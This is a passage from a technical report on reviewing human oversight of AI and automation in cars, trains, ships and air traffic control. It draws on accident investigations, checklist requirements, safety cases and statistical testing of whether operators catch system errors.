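| Would the person have enough information to take over? | To be decided | The alert left the operator no useful time |
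| Are there enough skilled crew to recover if the AI fails? | Yes, one trained operator per car | Uber had cut the crew from two to one about five months earlier |
| Does anyone check that the person is watching? | Not a question in Kirwan's printed table | Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the footage |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when the system first detected her. An alert driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly could have stopped in about 56 metres. When the alert finally sounded, the car was less than four metres from her. Judging the designers by the first distance is a little unfair, because sounding an alarm for every uncertain object would produce so many false alarms that operators would stop responding. But they could have designed the car to slow down while the system was unsure, which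 would have given both the software and the operator more time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators contributed. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A reviewer shouldn't take that as proof that human oversight of the car was adequate, because Uber had given the operator the job of watching a mostly successful system for hours, then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she had stopped watching.

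The Tempe crash is also a warning about relying on training. The operator was trained and paid to supervise the car, whereas a private driver has less preparation and is freer to decide that the system no longer needs watching.

### Grades of automation on the railway

Rail engineers use five grades of automation (GoA), which describe how staff and equipment divide the work of running a train.

| Grade | Normal driving | Staff on the train |
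|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver drives on sight | Driver |
| GoA1 | The driver drives; equipment can enforce signals and speed limits | Driver |
| GoA2 | Equipment starts and stops the train between stations | Driver in the cab, who handles doors or emergencies |
| GoA3 | Equipment drives | Attendant, who can help in an emergency |
| GoA4 | Equipment does everything, including managing many failures | None required |

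Rail's grades of automation (GoA) don't measure how much AI a train uses. Cities such as Copenhagen have run GoA4 metros for decades with conventional automation, on tracks that people and cars can't easily enter. A GoA2 train with a neural network that detects obstacles may raise harder questions about errors and trust than a driverless metro that follows fixed rules. Reviewers should record the grade and EASA's AI level separately.

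A train driver at GoA2 has a similar problem to a car driver at SAE Level 2, since both supervise equipment that does most of the driving. The train driver knows the route and has formal training, but can't steer around an obstacle. A fast train may not stop in time even if the driver reacts perfectly, so testing should measure how far ahead the system detects a hazard as well as how quickly the driver brakes.

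Much of the current work on AI for railways concerns the control centre. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with specialists from the Swiss and German railways, describes dispatchers who have to change a train's speed, route or platform after a delay or a defect. They must decide within minutes in an emergency, but may have up to a few hours for smaller adjustments.

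The railways are exploring two ways to use AI to reschedule trains. In a highly automated system, the AI detects a problem, chooses a new schedule and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In joint decision-making, the dispatcher and the AI each propose solutions and check the other's. The paper is a perspective article and doesn't report which arrangement leads to better decisions.

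Kirwan's questions about negotiation suit joint decision-making well. The highly automated version needs different questions, because a supervisor who changes a priority setting may affect hundreds of later decisions without approving any of them individually. A small delay the AI accepts at one junction can spread across the network, so the person who sees the consequences may not be the one who supervised the decision. The team should follow a seeded fault through the neighbouring control areas before deciding whether anyone caught the error in time.

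Mussi and colleagues also describe a "last time to decide", which power grid operators calculate by subtracting the time an action needs from its deadline. If a train has to take a different route by 10:20 and the new route takes six minutes to arrange, the dispatcher has to decide by 10:14. A dispatcher's display could show that time beside the AI's proposal, and reviewers could then check whether reading the explanation leaves the dispatcher enough time to consider an alternative.

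### Testing silent failure: the Cambrian line, 2017

Drivers on the Cambrian line in Wales see speed limits on a display in the cab, sent by radio, instead of on signs beside the track. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed restrictions that should have appeared on the display. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but no accident followed.

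Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explained the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and failed to load the restrictions, but the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. The software was conventional, but an AI dispatcher that lost part of its input could fail in the same way.

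The speed limit existed to give people at the crossing enough warning. If they could see a train 200 metres away, for example, they would have 24 seconds to get clear at 30 km/h but only nine at 80 km/h.

On the Cambrian line, the signallers' screen did not show what the trains were receiving, so even a conscientious signaller who checked it would have confirmed the wrong information. Yet the supplier had claimed this check as the independent safeguard its design needed. A reviewer might also have pointed to the screen and answered yes to Kirwan's question about whether people have enough non-AI displays.

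The question needs to change slightly, to "Does the display show what reached the vehicle, and does that information come back by a separate route?" An engineer can test this by deleting a restriction after the signaller's computer has recorded it but before the train receives it. The design passes if the system detects the difference or stops the train. A driver noticing the missing restriction is not enough, even though staff discovered the real fault from a driver's report. Drivers may remember a restriction they pass every day, but they are unlikely to remember one that began that morning.

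The team should also repeat the test after a restart, an update and a change of shift. The equipment on the Cambrian line had worked with the restrictions in place before it restarted, so a test during normal running would have missed the fault.

### The new code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026 but isn't mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments expect to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, a reviewer can use the code as a standard of good practice, but should check with the country where the ship is registered before calling any part of it a legal duty.

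Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if it carries anyone. Different masters may take charge at different stages of a voyage, but only one at a time.

The code also separates planning from immediate control. An autonomous navigation system may draw up or modify a voyage plan, but can't use the plan until the master approves it. The system may steer to avoid a collision without approval. This distinction is sensible for a checklist because an officer usually has time to study a route but may not have time to approve each turn.

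Under the code, people who have to take over should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. They should also have an override that is simple, independent of the system it controls and able to give them control immediately. Reviewers should test both requirements, since a remote master may have a working override but not know which nearby ship is turning. The code doesn't specify how many seconds are ample, so the designer and the country where the ship is registered have to agree on a number for each kind of voyage.

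A ship that leaves its safe operating limits should enter a planned fallback state and alert its crew or remote operators. The right state depends on where the ship is. Stopping the engines may be reasonable in open water, but near the coast it could leave the ship drifting towards rocks. The team should test the fallback in the worst wind, current and traffic that the ship's operating limits allow.

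### Testing cross-checks: the Royal Majesty, 1995

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. None of the more than 1,500 people on board was hurt. The ship had conventional automation, not AI, and as a passenger ship it would also fall outside IMO's new code.

In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty on Rose and Crown Shoal* (1997), the NTSB traced the navigation error to a loose antenna cable. About an hour after departure, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver gave a brief alarm and then displayed a few small letters to show the change. The autopilot kept using the estimates for about 34 hours.

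An automatic comparison should have caught the problem. It checked the GPS position against a separate estimate from speed and heading, but by then the GPS position also came from speed and heading, so the two agreed. The officers also had radar, a depth sounder and Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, but they took the position they plotted each hour from the GPS.

The *Royal Majesty* would have done well on a question about whether independent displays exist, because its officers had several, but they didn't use them properly. The NTSB also found that one officer mistook a different buoy on the radar for the one he expected, and that another told the master the ship had passed a buoy, although he hadn't seen it. Reviewers need to ask which sources the officers compare, how often, and what they do when the sources disagree. An answer such as "the officer monitors the position"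 would be too vague.

The error grew so slowly that it is hard to reproduce in a simulator. It reached 17 miles over 34 hours, an average of half a mile an hour, so a 40-minute exercise would produce an error of only a third of a mile. The test team should start some sessions with a large error already present and give the officer a tidy record of earlier positions, as a colleague would at a change of watch. The team should then introduce lights, depths and buoys that contradict the record, one at a time, and count how many contradictions the officer explains away before checking an independent source.

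Under IMO's code, designers should keep the means of detecting a fire independent of the means of confirming it. The navigation chapter doesn't include the same requirement for the ship's position, although existing maritime rules still apply and the risk assessment has to consider events that affect several systems at once. A reviewer should add the requirement explicitly.

### One person supervising several vehicles

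Remote supervisors do at least two jobs. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes through a communication link. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself, but a person gives it information or permission when needed, for example when roadworks block its lane. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during a half-second delay, so remote driving needs a strict limit on delay. The delay can be longer in remote assistance if the vehicle can wait safely for a response.

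Requests can also arrive together. Suppose one person assists ten cars, each of which needs help for three minutes every two hours. That person is busy for only about a quarter of the time, but even if the requests are independent, about one in five will come while another car already needs help (1 − 0.975⁹ ≈ 0.20). If all ten cars ask at once, the last one will wait 27 minutes.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a surge in requests to the remote workers who support Waymo's driverless cars. The cars can cross a junction with dark traffic lights, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The figures are Waymo's own and don't show how long each car waited,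 but they are good evidence that a team shouldn't set staffing levels from average demand.

IMO deals with this risk in several ways. If a centre approved to control one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Displays for several ships should group alerts by ship and let an operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. The code doesn't set a maximum number of ships per person, which is reasonable because two ships entering port may be harder to supervise than five in open water.

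Experience may matter more when the operator is ashore. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2018 study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators did better at high-stakes oversight and avoided unnecessary interventions. The IMO wants remote operators to meet at least the international standard for seafarers and to have extra training in remote work. *The Role of Workforce Planning* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) includes "intervention timing" in its list of new skills for maritime staff and "anomaly sensemaking" in its list for rail staff. These lists are conceptual, so they can help in choosing training subjects but not in deciding how much training is enough.

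Transfers of control need their own test. The code requires that only one place can control the ship at a time, that everyone can see which place it is, and that control is never lost during a transfer. The team should break the connection halfway through a transfer and ask the people at both ends who is in charge, because the next alarm could go unanswered if each thinks the other is.

### What to keep, change and add

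The three accidents and incidents support keeping most of Kirwan's questions about errors, data and independent information. The checklist needs its largest additions to cover the Tempe crash and remote supervision.

| Change | Requirement | How to apply it to cars, trains and ships |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | End users take part in hazard identification | Include ordinary drivers, signallers, seafarers or remote staff, as appropriate |
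| Keep unchanged | The person can reject wrong advice without losing control | Count wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected |
| Keep unchanged | Logs are available after a failure | Include what the person saw and who had control |
| Set a new threshold | The person has time to respond | Measure from the first useful cue to a safe manoeuvre, for the slowest expected users |
| Set a new threshold | Explanations suit the task | A dispatcher may have minutes to read; a driver may need a single symbol |
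| Set a new threshold | Workload stays manageable | Test long quiet periods, and several vehicles asking for help together |
| Set a new threshold | Users know how the AI fails | Assess professionals; assume that private drivers have had no training |
| Add | The system detects a disengaged operator and responds | Test gaze, missed hazards and the response when warnings fail |
| Add | The vehicle can reach a fallback state alone | Check that the place where it stops is safe |
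| Add | The system copes with delayed or lost communication | Break the link during normal running and during a transfer of control |
| Add | A supervisor can manage the assigned number of vehicles | Set the limit from the worst credible surge in demand |
| Add | Buyers understand what the system can't do | Test the name, advertising and instructions on people new to it |

When the operator is a private driver, someone new must be responsible for Kirwan's 43 requirements on competencies and organisational readiness. The manufacturer can take on the training requirements by building instructions into the car, and the user acceptance requirements by studying how owners use the system after sale. The requirements on pay and staffing don't apply to the driver but do apply to anyone the manufacturer employs to help the car remotely.

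UNECE's regulation on driver assistance offers a useful model for wording requirements. It uses "shall" for requirements the system always has to meet, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent it, and "shall be designed to" where assessors have to examine the design because a performance test would be difficult. A checklist team could word its own requirements the same way. "The car shall warn a driver who looks away" would need a pass in every relevant test, while "the car shall aim to stop outside the traffic lane" would need results from many places and a reason for each failure.

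## From a completed checklist to a claim of safety

The designers of the Sequence Assistant answered 95 requirements for its human factors review in a one-day meeting, and Stroeve and colleagues report "generally good compliance". Eight tower controllers then tried the assistant in a realistic simulator in spring 2025 and valued it as an extra safety net. But when Stroeve and colleagues published these results in July 2026, nobody had tested whether controllers notice when the assistant's sequence is wrong.

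A manager who saw only the completed checklist might conclude that the design meets its requirements, so the controller and the assistant are safe together. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The list covers what matters for safety.
2. The answers are true.
3. The qualities on the list, such as situation awareness, affect safety.
4. A design that meets each requirement separately also works as a whole.
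5. Test results hold in rare conditions.
6. The answers stay true after the system enters service.

The second premise is already in doubt, because compound questions, pooled verdicts and disagreements between evaluators can all produce wrong answers. The review of the Sequence Assistant adds another example. The designers cited blinking or highlighted flight strips to justify answering "yes" when asked whether the AI detects human errors, whether it tells controllers they have misunderstood it, and whether it shows how it represents the situation. In the later simulation, controllers asked the designers to clarify what the blinking meant.

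### Does the list cover what matters?

Kirwan's set of requirements has kept growing. His 2025 article lists 165, and HAIQU, the web application based on his review method, contains 180. Regular updates are a good sign, but a team that met every requirement on the earlier list may not have considered the later additions.

A hazard analysis provides a separate check. In theirs for the Sequence Assistant, Stroeve and colleagues include the hazard that pilots misunderstand a change of sequence and enter the runway without clearance. A reviewer who thinks only about the controller and the AI could easily miss this hazard, because the pilots never see the assistant's display.

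Hazard analyses have gaps too. The HAZOP on the Sequence Assistant brought together three controllers, a tower supervisor who also managed the product, and two people who ran the session and took notes. They considered what the assistant might display and how controllers would react, including when a sequence was wrong. But no data scientist took part, so they didn't examine how the system's data collection or calculations could fail.

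A team can get a rough idea of how much it has missed by asking two groups to look for hazards independently. Suppose one group finds 20 hazards, the other finds 16, and 8 appear on both lists. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

estimated total = (20 × 16) / 8 = 40

The two groups found 28 different hazards between them, so about 12 may remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

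Defenders of the checklist can fairly reply that no safety method finds every hazard, and that regulators approve aircraft anyway. For most purposes, it is enough to make the more modest claim that at least one requirement addresses each known hazard and that people have looked for hazards independently of the checklist. To show this, the team can draw up a table that matches hazards to requirements. Any hazard without a requirement is a gap. The table may also include requirements that match no listed hazard, and these may only concern convenience or may point to a hazard that nobody has written down.

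### Do the measured qualities affect safety?

Some researchers doubt that qualities such as situation awareness explain anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors specialists are prone to "folk models", and used complacency about automation as their main example. They made three charges:

- **Folk models replace one label with another.** To say that a controller missed an error because she was complacent adds little if "complacent" just means that she didn't check.
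- **No evidence can disprove them.** If the same controller catches the next error, someone can say that her complacency had passed.
- **People stretch them too far.** They apply an idea from one setting to situations it was never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited many experiments on all three constructs. Researchers can measure the constructs through behaviour, physiological signals and ratings, and test whether the measurements predict performance. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance. For example, two controllers may handle the same traffic equally well, but one may have no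 capacity left for an emergency.

The criticism is strongest against explanations given after an accident. If an investigator says that a crew lost situation awareness, and the only evidence is that they crashed, the explanation is circular. The criticism is weaker against a test in which controllers predict the assistant's next action before anyone knows how the session will end. Their predictions could turn out to be unrelated to whether they catch the assistant's errors, and that result would count against the construct.

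Dekker renewed his criticism of situation awareness in 2015. Defenders of the idea replied in *Broken components versus broken systems* that they would agree with him if the concept meant treating people as broken components, but they argued that awareness belongs to the whole system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to the widely shared view of people as parts of a work system.

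This objection is useful to a reviewer even if the constructs are sound. When a flying-school aircraft arrives without an electronic strip, asking whether the controller has "good situation awareness" treats the whole problem as one of the controller's mental state. It is better to ask who knows about the aircraft, whether the assistant has that information, and how it reaches anyone who needs it.

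A team can use the checklist without settling the dispute, because it can test the link to safety in its own simulator. For example, the team could present controllers with 40 wrong sequences and, shortly before each one, ask them what the assistant is about to do.

| Controller's answer | Wrong sequences caught |
|---|---|
| Correct | 18 of 20 |
| Incorrect | 9 of 20 |

This would be good evidence that awareness of the assistant matters for this task, although more skilled controllers may simply do better at both. If controllers caught 14 of 20 in both rows, the team would have little reason to treat a high awareness score as evidence of safety.

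### When requirements conflict

The designers of the Sequence Assistant have received conflicting advice about timing. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the HAZOP group suggested a short delay before the assistant changes the sequence, as one response to false alarms. The controllers in the simulation wanted faster updates and earlier explanations so they had more time to react. A delay of a few seconds might improve the answer to a checklist question about false alarms but worsen the answer to one about timely information.

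Controllers also found the assistant somewhat conservative and said they each had a different working style. Designers could let it adapt to each controller, which might improve efficiency. But Stroeve and colleagues warn that this could reduce its safety benefit, complicate teamwork and training, and expose the controller and the employer to more legal liability. If an accident followed, a court might ask why the controller had chosen smaller margins.

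Sometimes "no" is the better answer to a checklist question. The designers answered no to whether the AI makes its trade-offs visible, because they thought this would demand too much of a busy controller. Adding the information to the main display would meet that requirement but could violate another on workload.

The qualities also affect one another. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that the situation awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task fell by about 20% as workload rose. A team that tests awareness in light traffic and workload in heavy traffic could therefore get two good results and still not know whether controllers understand the situation when they are busy.

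### Why a percentage score misleads

A single score hides these conflicts and treats every requirement as equally important. Suppose a team reviews two versions of an assistant against the same 95 requirements.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 90 (95%) | 80 (84%) |
| Requirements not met | Controllers don't notice wrong sequences in time; the display doesn't mark old data; three minor points | Fifteen minor points of layout and wording |

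Version A has the higher score, but B is clearly the safer choice.

The team could also raise B's score without changing the design, for example by reclassifying ten of the fifteen noes as "not applicable". B would then meet 80 of 85 requirements, or 94%. The score also depends on how many requirements the list's author split each subject into. Kirwan's set has 13 requirements on explainability and 7 on abnormal events and emergencies, so explainability counts for nearly twice as much in an unweighted percentage.

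Managers need a summary, but even a score that gives more weight to the important questions would let good answers on training or display design make up for a fault that could cause a collision. Stroeve and colleagues use a better rule, under which one unacceptable area stops a design from advancing and the team has to justify any area that is merely tolerable. They judged the Sequence Assistant's safety to be tolerable or acceptable, but thought that responsibility and liability might be unacceptable. They concluded that the system wasn't ready for testing in an operational environment, despite its good results on the checklist.

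EASA gives similar advice about its own framework for trustworthy AI. The framework has four themes (AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics), which EASA says are "most useful when they are considered together, rather than as separate checklists".

For example, Stroeve and colleagues report that the Sequence Assistant's designers trained its arrival-time model on about 10,000 landings from training simulations, although an earlier account said its predictions rested on tens of thousands of past landings. Its predictions may therefore be less reliable in unusual wind or for military aircraft. Data scientists could correctly report that the model is accurate on the test data, interface designers that its explanations are clear, and instructors that controllers know how to use the tool, even if no controller can tell when the wind is outside the range the model has learned.

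### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the team runs the missing test, and every controller catches the wrong sequence. If the controllers respond independently, the highest miss rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* successes, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
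| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 trials without a miss. With one fault per 40-minute session, the trials would take about 2,000 hours. One miss would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

It is tempting to save time by giving 30 controllers 100 faults each, which makes 3,000 trials. But responses from the same person tend to be alike. Even with a fairly low correlation of 0.05 between one controller's responses, the 3,000 trials would contain only as much information as about 500 independent ones:

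3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 504

The upper bound would then be about 0.6%, six times the target. The controllers would also learn to expect faults. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images missed about 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The participants were not controllers, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people who catch frequent errors will also catch rare ones.

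Road vehicles have the same problem on a much larger scale. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the US.

It would be unreasonable to demand thousands of simulator sessions for every assistant, and a designer could object that nobody could approve anything by this standard. The team can learn more from each session by concentrating on the errors that are hardest to notice. It can also rely on other protections, such as the pilot's decision to abandon a landing, provided that it tests them too.

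Computer models can extend the evidence. Stroeve and colleagues propose simulating the runway with virtual controllers and pilots whose response times vary, then running the model many times to estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it shouldn't. The model can cover far more traffic than a human trial. But if the modellers assume that controllers miss 5% of errors and the real figure is 20%, the estimate will still be wrong after a million runs, even though it will be very precise.

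### Why the two error rates can't simply be multiplied

An accident usually requires more than a human mistake. If the assistant is wrong in 1% of sequence changes and controllers miss 10% of errors in a test, the estimated rate of changes that are both wrong and missed is 0.1%. This estimate is valid only if controllers are no more likely to miss the assistant's actual errors than the ones in the test.

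In this invented example, the team looks at 100,000 sequence changes. One in ten happens in difficult conditions, with unusual wind and heavy traffic.

| | Ordinary conditions | Difficult conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence changes | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong changes | 180 (0.2%) | 820 (8.2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Share that controllers miss | 5% | 55% | |
| Wrong changes missed | 9 | 451 | 460 |

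Now suppose the team's simulator test also has difficult conditions one time in ten. The average miss rate is then 10% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%), so multiplying the two averages predicts 100 missed errors. The actual number is 460, because the assistant makes most of its errors when controllers are least able to catch them.

One scenario that Stroeve and colleagues describe has this pattern. The assistant mispredicts an arrival because its training data don't represent the wind well, and it moves a departure ahead of the landing. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change and clears the departure by following the flight strips. By then the arriving aircraft is too close, and its crew have to abandon the landing. Bad weather could plausibly cause both the wrong prediction and the distraction.

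The dependence can also mean that fewer errors get through, because controllers may watch the traffic more closely in a storm and catch errors they would miss on a quiet afternoon. Without evidence about how the failures overlap, the team can only say that somewhere between none and all of the 1,000 wrong changes will get through. To narrow that range, the team should replay the assistant's real errors in the conditions that produced them and measure how many of them the controllers catch.

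### How a safety case connects the evidence

A checklist organises evidence by subject, while a safety case organises it around a claim and shows how each hazard, requirement and test result bears on that claim. The safety case also states the operating limits, the conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold.

For the Sequence Assistant, the argument depends on how a controller rejects a change. Kirwan's article left the length of the veto window open, but Stroeve and colleagues report that a changed strip blinks for ten seconds and the new order then stays on the screen. A controller who disagrees selects a different aircraft and clears it by radio, and the assistant updates the sequence to match. The controller can therefore still reject the change after the blinking stops, which makes the clearance a more important safeguard than the ten-second limit.

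The fragment below is an illustration based on the published results, not part of an official safety case.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong sequences from the assistant don't make runway conflicts more likely than they are today |
| Operating limits | The single runway at Alicante; up to 40 movements an hour; wind within the range of the training data; the current model and display |
| Hazard | The controller follows a wrong sequence and clears a departure into a gap that is too short |
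| Requirement | Controllers notice a wrong sequence and reject it before they give the clearance |
| Evidence for the claim | Eight controllers used the assistant in a simulator with traffic of up to 40 movements an hour; it adjusted when they changed the order |
| Evidence missing or against | No test with deliberately wrong sequences; a model trained on simulated landings; requests for more time to react |
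| Verdict | The evidence doesn't yet support the claim |
| Next steps | Test the model on recorded traffic; give controllers sequences with gaps that are slightly too short |

The "yes" answer to the checklist question about overriding the AI is still correct, but the safety case shows that it covers only the last step of the requirement, after the controller has noticed the error.

The operating limits need evidence as well. The limit of 40 movements comes from the busiest traffic in the simulation, so handling 45 would require another test. The wind limit works only if someone knows when the wind is outside the range. The designers could have the assistant switch itself off or display a warning, but they would then have to test whether controllers notice.

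Stroeve and colleagues recommend turning the assumptions behind an acceptable result into requirements for the next stage. For example, if the team assumed that the data link fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the engineers should have to build a link that reliable. This keeps a convenient assumption from being forgotten once the safety case is complete.

Even this weak case is enough to justify more simulator trials, where a missed error can't hurt anyone. A team should state which decision its safety case is meant to support, because live traffic requires much more evidence than another simulation.

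### The Nimrod Review: a safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel reached a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005 with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case contained serious errors and missed the main dangers, including the risk of fire from the duct. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified that risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

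Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a form to complete. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished.

A team could repeat this mistake with a human factors review. A full, signed table would look finished to anyone who didn't read it, even if 70% of the important answers were "to be decided". The cover page should therefore list each unresolved item that could contribute to an accident.

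The assumption that a system is "safe anyway" is harder to spot in a new system, which has no 30-year record, and may appear as confidence after a successful workshop. After the HAZOP on the Sequence Assistant, the controllers and the product manager believed they could compensate for the failures they had identified. They may be right, since they know the work well, but their belief belongs in the safety case as a claim to test, not as evidence that the safeguards work.

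The Nimrod safety case failed because people did it badly, which isn't a good reason to abandon safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who run the system. A tower supervisor can challenge a two-page argument, which makes it more useful than a 500-page one that only a consultant has read.

How well procedures work also depends on whether people take them seriously. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), Kirwan traces European air traffic organisations' interest in safety culture to two collisions, at Milan Linate airport in 2001 and over Überlingen in 2002, which convinced them that safety management systems and standard procedures were not enough alone. One test for an AI assistant is to ask the team for a case in which the review delayed a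 release or removed a feature. If nobody can think of one, the review may have become a formality.

### Monitoring the system in service

A safety case describes only one version of a system at one time, so the operator has to keep checking the system while it is in use. EASA wants authorities to ask how, after deployment, an operator will detect falling performance, changes in the incoming data (data drift), cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

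For the human side, *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how often the two reach conflicting decisions, and whether trust is shifting. These signs could reveal a problem before an accident happens. The paper is conceptual and gives no thresholds, so each operator would have to set its own.

An override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In this invented example, the rate halves in the first year for one of two reasons. The figures are per 1,000 sequence changes.

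| | First month | A year later: better AI | A year later: less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Overrides of wrong changes | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| Overrides of right changes | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Override rate | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong changes that get through | 10 | 4 | 30 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but more than seven times as many errors get through in the second of them. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to check some of the changes controllers accepted. In a random sample of 300 accepted changes, a specialist would expect to find about one error if the AI had improved and about nine if controllers had stopped checking.

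The operator could begin collecting such evidence before it relies on the assistant. In a shadow trial, the system computes sequences from live traffic without showing them to controllers, and specialists later compare the sequences with what happened. This would test the arrival-time model against real wind and real pilots without putting anyone at risk. It wouldn't show how controllers react to the advice, so the operator would still need simulations and a cautious introduction in light traffic.

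### Reporting AI errors that caused no harm

The logs won't record everything. If a controller notices a strange sequence and ignores it, the software may record an ordinary override. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours, but a harmless AI error may not qualify. The operator should add a simple local report for these cases, with the version of the AI, what it displayed, what the person believed at the time and what they did.

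People also need a reason to send the reports. Ziakkas and colleagues warn that staff may not report AI anomalies that seem technical rather than operational. Staff may also worry about being blamed, whether they followed the AI's advice or ignored it. Stroeve and colleagues explain that under just culture, it isn't fair to blame one controller if another would probably have done the same. Such blame would also discourage future reports.

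In an interview with the researchers, a director of the organisation behind the Sequence Assistant said that after an incident the organisation would relieve the controller, suspend the AI while specialists checked it, and save the logs. It would also resume operations quickly, probably with less traffic. The director promised constant monitoring of the AI's performance, but Stroeve and colleagues note that the organisation hasn't yet defined how it would monitor the risks or learn from operations. That is understandable for a prototype, but it would be a serious gap in an application to use the assistant with live traffic.

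### When to reopen the review

The director also said that new training data would have to pass a checklist or benchmark, including simulation, before the organisation used them. The rule is sensible, but a benchmark of the AI alone could miss effects on the people who work with it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the human-AI team worse. Users learn where the old version makes mistakes, and the new version may fail in cases where they have learned to trust the AI. The test should therefore include controllers who are used to the old version.

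Systems that keep learning during operation are even harder to assess because, as Stroeve and colleagues point out, their design never settles into a stable version. If an operator doesn't know which version its controllers were using at a given time, it can't tell which test results apply.

The operator should agree in advance which events will reopen the review, so that nobody has to argue for it after a busy week. These would be reasonable triggers for the Sequence Assistant:

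| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or training data | Accuracy on recorded traffic; detection of wrong sequences by experienced users |
| New display, alert or explanation | Time to notice a change; understanding; workload |
| More traffic, a new approach procedure or unfamiliar aircraft | Hazard analysis; operating limits; loss of the AI at the new traffic level |
| Fewer staff or less training | Workload; recovery after a failure |
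| An incident, or several similar reports | Every answer that the event calls into question |
| Overrides or audited errors outside the agreed range | Accuracy of the AI; how much wrong advice controllers accept |
| A year without any of these | A sample of the most important answers |

The operator should compare each new version with the last one that went through a full review, as well as with the version it replaces. Otherwise, small losses can add up without triggering a review. Suppose the operator accepts any update that lowers the detection of wrong sequences by no more than two percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by one point would all pass, and detection could fall from 90% to 80%.
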